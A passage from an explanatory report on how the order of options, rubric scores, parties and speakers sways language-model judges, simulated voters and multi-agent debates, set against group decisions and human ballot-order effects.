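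DIAL covers many more judges. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 models, 18 open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and three commercial. Each model compared pairs of chatbot answers, drawn from three collections, in both orders. The estimated position effects varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the first answer while others favoured the second. Judges with larger estimated effects generally changed their verdicts more often when the answers were swapped.

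The three models that Zheng and colleagues tested generally favoured the first answer, but this no longer holds as a general rule for judges. The change may not be a trend over time, because the 2023 judges compared chatbot answers, while the 2026 judges in BayesJudge used different prompts and compared news summaries that differed much more in quality. Finding out which position a particular judge favours requires testing it with the prompt it will use.

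The direction of position bias matters when developers combine several judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the biases of different judges can cancel out. This works only if some judges favour the first position and others the second, but their own three judges all favour the second. If these three voted on a single order of each pair, the summary shown second would have an advantage in every vote.

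### Scoring one answer at a time

A developer might try to avoid the problem by asking the judge to score each answer separately, so that there is no second answer to swap. But the prompt often includes a rubric that lists the possible scores with a description of each, and that list also has an order.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether judges favour scores at certain places in the rubric. For a five-point scale they used ten orderings, so that each score appeared exactly twice in each place. A judge that ignores position should then choose each place 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserve. The results for news summaries were:

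| Judge | Chose the first score listed | Chose the last score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Given the same prompts and texts, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first score and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. Each model's preference was the same on the other three datasets, which included short stories and chatbot conversations. When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and relevance, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

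Shifts of a few percentage points can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked several answers to the same question by score and found that reordering the rubric changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of questions. The rubric contains nothing about any particular answer, so its order doesn't directly favor one. But reordering it shifts the scores, and a small shift is enough to change the winner when several answers have similar scores. A group recommender that asks a model to score each restaurant separately could have the same problem.

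### Quality gaps, model size and reasoning

Tests on judges support the logistic model's prediction that position matters most when the two options are close. According to Xu and colleagues, *Judging the Judges*, a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, found that the difference in quality between two answers has a significant effect on position bias, while the difference in length does not. Cai and colleagues cite the same study as showing that order sensitivity varies with the difficulty of the comparison, the judge and the task.

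Swap-test results are hard to compare between studies because some pairs are harder to judge than others. When the order of the options was swapped, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35% of the MT-Bench pairs and GPT-4o-mini on about 33% of the SummEval pairs. GPT-4o-mini probably had the easier task, because SummEval compares 16 different summarisation systems, while each MT-Bench pair was two attempts by one model. The similar rates therefore don't mean that the two models are equally biased.

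The evidence on model size is mixed, and size alone doesn't seem to predict how strong a judge's position bias will be. Lee and colleagues found more position bias in smaller judges, and in Zheng and colleagues' test GPT-4 was steadier than the older GPT-3.5. In the rubric experiment, the larger GPT-OSS model was close to neutral while the smaller one was biased, but the larger Gemma model had a stronger bias than the smaller one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the strength of the bias depends on the model's family and not its size. That conclusion doesn't fit well with the difference between the two GPT-OSS models, which belong to the same family.

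There is less to go on for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Cai and colleagues list the five judges whose verdicts changed most often when they swapped answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots:

- Mistral-Small 3.2
- Claude Haiku 4.5
- Qwen3-30B with its reasoning switched off
- GLM4-9B
- DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a very small reasoning model.

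DeepSeek-R1-1.5B shows that reasoning does not guarantee stable verdicts. But the model may be too small to judge well, in which case many of its changes could be noise. A better test would run one model on the same pairs with reasoning on and off, and compare how often its verdicts flip and in which direction.

DIAL's three commercial judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-4.1 nano) and the three in BayesJudge are small, cheap models, so their results may not apply to the same companies' flagship models. Order can still affect recent models, as it did when GPT-6 Luna answered shuffled multiple-choice questions.

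### Combining the two orders

Zheng and colleagues run both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise they record a tie. This rule prevents position alone from producing a winner, but it discards most of the data when the judge is strongly biased. If Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed on 908 of 1,000 pairs, it could name a winner on only the other 92, and some of those may be ties. The recorded ties are also ambiguous because they include both pairs of equal quality and pairs where the bias hid a real difference.

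Averaging the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, keeps more information. It removes the advantage of either position but, as Cai and colleagues point out, doesn't recover what an unbiased judge would have chosen. Suppose an unbiased judge would choose X 73% of the time (d = 1). With a bias of 0.8 in either direction, the judge chooses X 86% of the time in one order and 55% in the other, averaging about 70%. With a bias as strong as the estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures are nearly 100% and 2%, averaging 51%. The average still favours X, but detecting such a small margin takes thousands of verdicts.

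DIAL instead estimates a separate b for each judge and subtracts it. To test this correction, Cai and colleagues took the five order-sensitive judges and kept all the verdicts from one order but only 5% from the other. Rankings that ignored the order became markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while rankings that included b stayed stable. The corrected rankings also stayed stable when the researchers then added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content. The method works well for ranking many chatbots from thousands of comparisons, but a group asking one question about one dinner doesn't have enough data to estimate b for its own case.

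Xu and colleagues found that a few random orderings of a rubric give most of the benefit of ten. Among the judges that improved, three orderings gave about two thirds of the gain in agreement with human scores that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones. The gain came mainly from strongly biased judges. For the others, reordering evened out the positions without clearly bringing the scores closer to human ones.

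A model can reach the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. When Zheng and colleagues added three example judgments to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they warn that higher consistency may not mean higher accuracy. They also took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one by repeating the list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. A swap test would not reveal this preference for length, because the padded answer is longer in either position.

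### From judging texts to choosing for a group

A swap test works directly on a group choice. Suppose Ana's prompt contains everyone's ratings of the noodle bar and the pizzeria, followed by a list of the two restaurants. She can swap the restaurants in the list and leave the ratings unchanged. If the recommendation systematically follows the first or second place in the list, the procedure violates neutrality at some profile. Such a failure is plausible because many models show this kind of bias when they judge two texts.

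The size of the bias may be quite different, however. A judge reads the evidence for an option in the option's own text, so a swap moves the option and its evidence together. In Ana's prompt, the evidence for the pizzeria is spread across three people's ratings, and the pizzeria may appear in each person's row and again in the final list. Reordering the options in every row as well as in the final list moves much more of the prompt than reordering the list alone, and could have a larger effect.

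The tasks also differ in how clear the answer is. There is no agreed formula for which of two summaries is better, and position can matter a lot when they are close. A group choice can be only arithmetic if the prompt names a rule, and the models Du tested did this arithmetic without errors. When the prompt leaves the rule open, the restaurants may be close under one rule and far apart under another. In the opening example, the pizzeria leads the noodle bar by one point on the sum of ratings but by 4 to 1 on the lowest rating. The same positional bias could change the recommendation of a model that roughly adds up the ratings and have no effect on one that compares the lowest ratings.

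Model judges compare the quality of texts and don't count support from several people, so swap tests on them provide no evidence about anonymity. A model could pass every test that swaps the restaurants and still give Ana's ratings twice the weight of Chloe's.

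## Ballots and long lists: reordering the options

Groups often choose from long lists, such as dozens of projects competing for a share of a city's budget. A pair of texts has only two orders, but 24 projects have about 6 × 10²³, which is too many to test. Experimenters therefore reverse the list, or shuffle it many times, and check whether the result changes and whether options do better in some positions than in others.

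### A simulated vote on a city budget

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) tested how order affects votes in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. In an earlier online experiment, 180 university students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects in Zurich, from bird houses to night buses. The researchers gave the same list and voting instructions to two language models, Meta's LLaMA-2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and told each to vote as a university student in Zurich. Each model cast 180 ballots in each version of the test. Each ballot named exactly five projects, and the researchers ranked the projects by number of votes.

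Here the models voted, and the aggregator was the count, which ignores order. But order can still affect the result through the ballots. If a project gains votes because of its place on the list, the procedure as a whole favours some options in advance.

There were three versions of the list. In the reversed list, each project presumably kept its number.

| Version | First line | Last line |
|---|---|---|
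| Original | #1 Planting workshops | #24 Car-free Langstrasse |
| Reversed order | #24 Car-free Langstrasse | #1 Planting workshops |
| Reversed numbers | #24 Planting workshops | #1 Car-free Langstrasse |

A voter influenced only by a project's position in the list should change its votes when the order is reversed, but not when only the project numbers change. A voter drawn to particular numbers should do the opposite.

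Reversing the list of projects reshuffled LLaMA-2's collective ranking. Kendall's tau between the rankings from the original and reversed lists was −0.2, so about 60% of the 276 pairs of projects switched order. Two unrelated rankings of 24 projects would give a value at least this far from zero about one time in six, so the original ranking was no use for predicting the new one.

Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues also varied the temperature, and the collective rankings at 1.0 were similar to those at 0.5 and 1.5 (tau above 0.8). This is only a rough substitute for repeating the vote under identical conditions, but if 180 ballots were too few to give a stable ranking, these rankings would have differed much more.

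GPT-4 was steadier when the order of the projects was reversed, but reversing their numbers disturbed its ranking more and moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. LLaMA-2 kept two of its top three projects at the top when only the numbers changed. So LLaMA-2 seems to have responded more to a project's position in the list, and GPT-4 more to its number, which is a label effect. Shuffling the list would not remove the label effect if each project kept its number.

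Yang and colleagues found that the voters gave convincing reasons for their choices under every version of the list, and the change was visible only in the totals. LLaMA-2 also voted far more often than the students did for some children's projects, including a festival listed third in the original order. Reversing the list changed the ranking so much that it is hard to tell how much of the festival's support was due to its position.

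### How order can matter without helping the top

Yang and colleagues expected a primacy effect but didn't find one. They measured the correlation between a project's number and its final rank, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. GPT-4's were all between −0.09 and 0.02, and LLaMA-2's largest was 0.33, with the reversed list.

The test could have missed a moderate advantage for early places, because with 24 projects a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test also measures a steady rise or fall along the list, so it could miss an advantage for the middle or for both ends. The list also grouped the projects by district, with six each from the north, south, east and west in that order, so a preference for northern projects would look like primacy in the original list and recency in the reversed one.

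Even a perfect test for primacy can miss a strong dependence on order. Suppose a voter choosing among a bike lane, a repair workshop and a garden always picks the option right after the garden, or the first option if the garden is last. Across the six possible orders, the voter picks each position twice, so no position has an advantage. But reversing any of these lists changes the winner. If the list is garden, bike lane, workshop, the voter picks the bike lane, and if it is reversed, the voter picks the workshop. No real model follows this rule, but an option can look better or worse depending on its neighbours, and reversing a list changes which option each one follows.

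Small changes in individual ballots can have a large effect when one model casts all of them. Suppose each simulated voter picks a project with probability 30%, and reordering the list lowers this to 25%. With 180 voters, the project loses nine votes on average, compared with random variation of about six votes in either direction. With 18,000 voters, it loses 900 votes and the random variation is only about 61. Adding voters shrinks the random variation relative to the number of votes, but it doesn't shrink the bias, because every simulated voter has the same one. Some people read from the top, some skip around and some have decided before they see the list, so part of the effect can cancel out among human voters.

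The simulated voters also voted much alike. At a temperature of 1.0, two GPT-4 ballots typically had three or four of their five projects in common, while two ballots filled in at random would share about one. This leaves few votes for the less popular projects, so a small shift in votes can move them a long way in the ranking. Tau counts changes at the bottom as heavily as changes at the top, although only the top projects get money. The projects cost 5,000 or 10,000 francs each, so the budget would pay for between 6 and 12 of them.

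### One model in place of many citizens

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, gave their simulated voters more personal detail. In an augmented democracy, each citizen would have a software agent that votes on individual policies for them. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers gave a model a volunteer's characteristics, such as age, education and political leaning, and the model predicted which of two policies that person would choose.

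Without extra training, the models always chose option A, the first one, when the temperature was zero. These predictions contain no information about what anyone wants, and the totals depend only on how the software arranges the pairs. If the software compares every pair and always puts the lower-numbered policy first, policy 1 wins all its comparisons and policy 67 wins none.

The researchers therefore trained the models on the volunteers' choices and included each choice in both orders. The most accurate trained model, LLaMA-2 7B, correctly predicted about 77% of the choices made by people outside the training data. But Gudiño and colleagues warn that predictions can still depend on order, and that consistency between the two orders is below 70% in some cases. This figure must refer to trained models if the untrained ones always chose A. Low consistency also limits accuracy, because when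 a model's answer changes with the order, one of the two answers must be wrong. At 70% consistency, the average accuracy over both orders can't exceed 85%, even if every consistent answer is right.

Some of these errors can cancel when many predictions are added up. Choices from 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how often the whole group chose each policy. Adding a trained model's predictions for other people raised this to about 75%. So a model can help estimate what a population wants even if its prediction for a particular person depends on which policy comes first.

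### Early places gain as lists grow

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, studied what happens as a list grows from 5 to 160 options. Their tasks had one correct answer, such as the passage that helps to answer a question or the diagnosis that fits a hospital record. The correct option was equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so a model that ignored position would choose from each fifth of the list about 20% of the time. With 160 possible diagnoses, the choices were distributed as follows:

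| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

All three models favoured the first 32 options, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never chose any of the last 64. The preference for early options grew with the length of the list and also appeared in other tasks. To check whether the models simply preferred low numbers, Lin and colleagues gave the early options high numbers and the late options low ones. The models still favoured the early options. Reversing the numbers in the Zurich vote was the same kind of control, but here the result clearly indicates that the models were responding to an option's position in the list.

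Longer lists also made the models less accurate. As the list grew from 5 to 160 options, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the diagnosis task fell from 85% to 9%. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, fell from 98.5% to 77.5%, and then to 49% with 640 options. This drop doesn't show that GPT-5.4 favoured early options, because a model can also make mistakes unrelated to position.

A constant bias can have a larger effect on a longer list. To see why, suppose a model gives each option a score and chooses it with probability proportional to e raised to that score. The best option scores 4 points more than each of the others, and every option in the first fifth of the list gets an extra 1.5 points because of its place. If the best option is equally likely to be anywhere, the results are:

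| Options | Model chooses the best option | Model chooses from the first fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 25% |
| 20 | 68% | 35% |
| 160 | 23% | 50% |

The bias and the best option's lead are the same in every row. But with 160 options, each of the 159 other options has a small chance of being chosen, and these chances add up, so most choices go to an option other than the best. Among these other options, the extra 1.5 points make early options more likely to be chosen.

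Lin and colleagues also found that, in real models, the correct option's lead over its strongest rival shrank as the list grew, and sometimes disappeared, mainly because the model's confidence in the correct option fell. Adding as many as 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt, without adding options, did not cause a similar decline. The number of options therefore seems to matter more than the length of the prompt.

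The researchers also identified the model's favourite among the wrong options, then inserted the correct answer at different places in the list. The later the correct answer appeared, the more often the model kept its original choice. If the same happens with a long list of proposals, a good proposal near the end could need a larger advantage to win than it would near the beginning.

Two changes to the procedure each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points with 160 options and weakened its bias towards options early in the list. One combines the model's choices from several shuffled versions of the list. The other divides the list into small groups, has the model choose a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one option is left. Asking the model to reason step by step also raised its accuracy but did little to reduce the bias.

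When the aim is to fund several projects, comparing them in small groups makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of which projects go in which group. If the two best projects are in the same group, one is eliminated in the first round while a weaker project from another group survives. With a fixed division based on the original list, the order of that list would again affect the result.

### Two lists with little position bias

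In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a list of 48 song titles. The songs were newly generated, so the models could not know them from training data. For each model, they created 1,440 simulated listeners with different ages, countries and favourite kinds of music. Each listener saw the titles in a new random order and chose four songs whose lyrics it would read next.

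Without position bias, each place on the list should receive about 120 of a model's 5,760 choices. Most models came close to this. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early places. People in the Music Lab study, the earlier experiment on which this one was based, preferred the top of a 48-song list much more strongly. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people didn't have the capacity to consider every song. A language model always receives the whole list, whereas a person can stop reading partway through.

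Position may matter more when it gives information about an option. In another part of the experiment, the listeners could see how many recommendations each song had already received. For some groups the order of the songs was still random, while for others the most recommended songs came first and the prompt explained this. In 12 of the 13 models, sorting the list moved the recommendations further from what listeners had recommended without seeing the counts. The models might have paid more attention to popularity, or they might have started to favour the top of the list once it had a meaning. Hashemi and colleagues propose testing these explanations by putting the least popular songs first. Until someone does this, people running a voting website that sorts proposals by current support can't assume that the even results from random lists apply to it.

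Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found a small order effect in a much shorter list. They trained language models on ratings from groups chosen to resemble the US population, and used GPT-5.2 to rank answers from five models. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, and the researchers shuffled the answers each time. Depending on its position in the list, an answer was ranked first 17.9% to 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge. With 15,000 rankings, chance alone would usually keep these shares within about 0.7 percentage points of 20%, so the effect is almost certainly real. The correlation between an answer's position in the list and its rank was only 0.047, which suggests that later answers did very slightly worse.

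The rankings were fairly stable. Two rankings of the same answers, usually from different orders, had an average tau of 0.776, meaning they agreed on about 89% of the pairs. But a bias of a few points can matter in a close comparison. In the study by Sana and colleagues, a model trained on ratings weighted to represent the population beat one trained on unweighted ratings in 52% of comparisons. If one of the two had always come first, such a bias might have created or hidden this narrow lead, but the shuffling prevented that.

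### Why the results differ

Hashemi and colleagues counted how often the option in each place won, while Yang and colleagues compared the complete results from two orders. The voter who always picks the option after the garden would pass the first test but fail the second. The even results for the song titles show that most models didn't favour particular places on average, but they don't show that a listener would have chosen the same four songs in a different order. Testing that would require giving the same listener several orders and comparing the changes with those that occur when the same order is repeated.

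List length is part of the explanation, since the bias toward early options in Lin and colleagues' experiments grew with the number of options. But it can't be the only factor, because most models handled 48 song titles with little bias, while LLaMA-2 couldn't reliably rank 24 projects. The amount of work per option probably matters too. A song title is a few words long, but the options in the diagnosis task averaged 116 tokens, so a prompt with 160 options exceeded 18,000 tokens. The model also had to compare each option with a patient's record.

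Clear preferences can protect a choice from position bias, as the logistic model for two options predicts. The simulated listeners seemed to have clear preferences. Hashemi and colleagues measured how unevenly the recommendations were spread over the songs, on a scale from 0 (every song receives the same number) to nearly 1 (one song receives them all). When nobody could see the counts, the average was 0.446 for the models and 0.187 for people. The models kept recommending the same songs wherever they appeared on the list, which would reduce the effect of position. Lyrics also contributed to these recommendations, so the figure doesn't measure preferences for titles alone.

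LLaMA-2's preferences in the Zurich vote look much weaker. Its ranking had almost no correlation with the students' ranking (tau = −0.04), and its results changed a lot with the voting method, for instance when it had to rank five projects instead of just naming them. GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, and its votes changed less when the order was reversed. The prompts in the order tests seem to have said little about the voters except that they were students in Zurich. When Yang and colleagues added personal interests in other tests, the ballots came closer to those of real students. Stating these interests might also make the ballots less sensitive to order, but order could still affect which of several transport projects a voter chooses, even if that voter clearly prefers transport.

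The model matters as well. LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023, and most of the models Hashemi and colleagues tested are newer. In the diagnosis task, two small models had the strongest bias, and the larger Qwen3-30B had less. But a model's general ability doesn't fully predict its bias. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B both scored 7 on the ability index Hashemi and colleagues used, but only GPT-4o mini favored early titles. Nobody has run all these models on the same lists, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model and how much from the task.

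### Ballot order in human elections

Order affects human voters too. California has set the order of candidates in statewide elections by lottery since 1975, so researchers can measure the effect. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai (2008) studied the elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, they detected no effect for major-party candidates. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being listed first, and minor-party candidates could double their share of the vote. In nonpartisan races, the candidate listed first gained about three points.

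The pattern fits the idea that order matters most when preferences are weak. A party label helps voters choose in a general election but not in a primary or a nonpartisan race. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for language models, because an election with a few candidates differs from a list of 24 projects or 160 diagnoses. Yang and colleagues didn't vary the order for the students, so their experiment can't show whether the models were more sensitive to order than people.

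California also rotates the names between districts, so that no candidate comes first everywhere. A simulated election can go further and give every voter a different random order, as Hashemi and colleagues did with the song titles. This takes no more requests than giving everyone the same list. It also works better than shuffling once for a single group choice, because that one order can decide the outcome. With 180 ballots in 180 random orders, each project would appear near the top on some ballots and near the bottom on others, so most of the effect of its position would cancel out within the same election.

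## Reordering the people: disputes, debates and collected opinions

Anonymity requires that people count equally wherever their wishes appear in the order. Most experiments that reorder people use arguments, answers or comments instead of ratings. The tasks include judging a dispute between two sides, debating in turns, and summarising dozens of opinions at once. None of these is quite a group choice, but each can show whether the same contribution has more influence in one position than in another.

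### Two parties before one judge

A court's decision shouldn't depend on which side the judge reads first. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models on 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, so neither outcome was clearly wrong. Five cases came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland.

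Other language models wrote the arguments. The judging model received the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, and named the winner. The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments and asked again. Each party kept its own name and argument, so the reversal is like moving Ana's whole row in the table of ratings.

The reversal test used trials in which GPT-5.1 argued for one side and GPT-4o for the other. These were the most and least persuasive of the four advocates, so one argument was usually better. Order tends to matter less when one option is clearly better, so two equally persuasive advocates would probably produce more reversals.

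The published fractions are consistent with 116 trials per judge. The fourth column, calculated from those fractions, shows how often each judge chose the first party in both orders and how often it chose the second party in both.

| Judge | Winner changed | Verdicts for the first party | First both times / second both times | Usual answer when given no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 18.1% | 43.5% | 3 / 18 | 97% |
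| Claude Sonnet 4.5, less thinking | 16.4% | 45.3% | 4 / 15 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8 / 5 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less thinking | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8 / 5 | 89% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 11 / 9 | 93% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 13.8% | 52.6% | 11 / 5 | 89% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 56.9% | 22 / 6 | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat | 16.4% | 53.0% | 13 / 6 | 92% |
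| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 25.9% | 40.5% | 4 / 26 | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 19.8% | 45.3% | 6 / 17 | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 21.6% | 40.9% | 2 / 23 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23.3% | 40.9% | 3 / 24 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 27.2% | 49.6% | 15 / 16 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 26.1% | 55.2% | 21 / 9 | 87% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 31.0% | 54.3% | 23 / 13 | 86% |
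| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 35 / 32 | 72% |
| Magistral Small (reasoning) | 37.9% | 40.5% | 11 / 33 | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | about 3 / 37 | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 31.0% | 57.8% | 27 / 9 | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 28.4% | 56.5% | 24 / 9 | 83% |

Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The winner changed least often with the large commercial models, in 11% to 18% of trials, and changed in at least 22% with smaller models from the same families.

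More reasoning did not generally make judges change their verdicts less often. In the table's ten pairs of similar judges that differ in how much they reason, the judge that reasoned more changed its verdict more often in seven pairs, less often in two and equally often in one. Most of the differences are small, but GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 58% to 31% with more reasoning.

### Which party gains, and how much is noise

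Suttle and Lillis tested whether each judge gave the first party significantly more or less than half of its verdicts. Their figures show a significant lean in seven judges, two towards the first party and five towards the second. (Their text counts eight, but the figures for Gemini show no clear lean.)

This test can miss a bias because a judge that picks the same party in both orders adds one verdict for the first place and one for the second, which dilutes any lean in the remaining trials. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more thinking falls just short of significance. But when changing the order changed its verdict, it favoured the second party 18 times and the first only 3 times. In 21 flips, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 600 tries.

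Counting only the changed verdicts, 12 of the 20 judges have a split that a fair coin would produce less than 5% of the time. Eight of these 12 lean towards the second party and four towards the first. The count of 12 is somewhat inflated because the trials reuse 15 cases and a limited stock of arguments, so they are not fully independent.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed the winner most often, in 67 of 116 trials. But its changes split almost evenly, so it may have been choosing nearly at random. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would change the winner in about 58 trials.

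The researchers did not rerun identical prompts containing both arguments, so they could not directly measure how often a judge's answer changes by chance. Instead, they asked each judge to decide the cases without any arguments and recorded how often it gave its usual answer. They concluded that reversing the order almost always had substantially more effect than this chance variation.

But the two figures are not directly comparable. If a judge gives its usual answer 89% of the time in every case, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%. If it instead always gives the same answer in most cases and picks at random between two answers in the rest, two runs disagree 11% of the time. The repeat baseline without arguments should therefore be between 11% and 20%.

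The same calculation gives a baseline of 3% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more thinking, far below its 18% reversal rate. For Mistral Small, the baseline is 12% to 21%, against a reversal rate of 35%. The reversal rates for both Gemini 3.1 Pro settings and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning are within their baseline ranges, and none of the three shows a significant lean, so there is little evidence that order affected them. The rates for Qwen3-32B without thinking and Magistral are also within their baseline ranges, but their changed verdicts clearly favour the second party.

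These baselines are rough because adding two opposing arguments could make a judge more or less certain. Rerunning the full prompt would resolve this uncertainty.

An experimenter also can't use a lawsuit to separate the order of people from the order of options, because each party asks for its own victory, and changing a party's position in the order also changes the position of an outcome. When friends are choosing dinner, Ana and Ben can both want the noodle bar, so an experimenter can change Ben's position without changing the restaurant's.

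### Human judges of a debate

People may favour the first speaker too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and decide who was guilty. Language models wrote the debates, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The sides took turns giving an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. Readers chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

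The first speaker therefore won 63% of the verdicts in one set of debates and 59% in the other. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side going first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. If the culprit was harder to identify in the second pair of stories, the same gap could appear even if order had no effect.

The reported significance level (p < 0.001) doesn't remove this problem. Adding readers gives a better estimate of how people judge each story, but there are still only four stories for comparing the two orders. Suttle and Lillis's design is better on this point because every trial appears in both orders.

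### Speaking early changes what others say

The two lawyers' arguments were finished before anyone decided which to show first. In a conversation, later speakers have heard the earlier ones, so changing who speaks first can change what everyone else says.

Researchers have studied this in multi-agent debate, in which several language models, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran debates among two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and each could see everything said so far. A majority vote over their final answers decided the result.

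The experiment tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions from four collections. The stronger model spoke either before or after the two weaker ones. To measure influence, the researchers also asked each model to answer alone. When the two sides' solo answers differed and the group later adopted one of them, the researchers counted the side that had given that answer as the winner.

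| Result | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side prevails in a disagreement | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group answers correctly | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first raised the stronger model's influence by 21 percentage points but the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. One reason is that the influence figure covers only about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point change affects roughly 9 in every 100. Some of these changes replace one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. When a group is choosing a restaurant, there may be no correct answer, so accuracy couldn't be used to measure who gained influence.

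Majority voting ignores the order of the speakers, so the effect must come from what the agents said and how they revised their answers. Another part of the experiment supports this. When the stronger model spoke last, Xu and colleagues found that instructing it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points, while instructing it to be more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points. An agent that readily agrees with others seems to lose more influence by speaking after them.

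The stronger model was also outnumbered when it spoke last. The two weaker agents were copies of the same model and could easily agree before it joined the debate. When it spoke first, it faced no opposing answers, and the next agent saw only the stronger model's answer. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of speaking early and avoiding an established majority. A debate among three different models, each taking every position, could help separate these effects.

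The advantage was smaller when the stronger model was much better than the weaker one. For each extra 10 points of difference in their accuracy when answering alone, the effect of speaking order on influence fell by about 4 points.

In a group chat, Ana might open with "Definitely the noodle bar". Ben slightly prefers the pizzeria but replies that noodles are fine. A chatbot reading the conversation sees two people in favour of the noodle bar, and moving Ben's message to the top won't recover his original preference. Asking everyone privately before the discussion would preserve it.

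### Reading the same answers in another order

An experimenter can isolate how order affects the model reading the answers by collecting independent answers and then changing only the order in which the model reads them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. Each agent first answered a question alone, then received the other agents' answers and could revise its own. The researchers compared a fixed order, a random order, and orders with the correct answers first or last.

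Putting the correct answers last worked best. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the reported gain in accuracy was 22.8% on both a logic task and a geometry task. GPT-4o-mini gained 3.2% to 4.0%. One sentence in the paper says that putting correct answers first worked best, but this contradicts its figures and stated conclusion. Since the answers already existed, the order could not have changed them, so the agents must have given later answers more weight when they revised their own.

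Speaking first helped in one experiment, and being read last helped in the other. These results are compatible because an early speaker can influence several later contributions, while a model that reads a finished set can still give the most weight to the last one.

Zhang and colleagues also built groups with 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to the same question, putting one side's answers first and then gradually adding the other's. They report that, under ideal conditions, half as many agents are enough to reverse the outcome. If this means that 20 late answers can match 40 early ones, each late answer has about twice the weight of an early one. But the detailed test of the 7-billion-parameter model used only three selected questions, so this is not a general estimate of how much more late answers count.

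In practice, nobody knows in advance which answers are correct, so the researchers developed a method that puts the answer with the most agreement last. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the logic task by 8.8% and GPT-4o-mini's by 2.0%. Agreement is useful evidence when several agents solve the same logic puzzle independently. But when people are choosing a restaurant, this method would give the largest group extra weight beyond what it already has from its size.

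### A final judge who reads the debate

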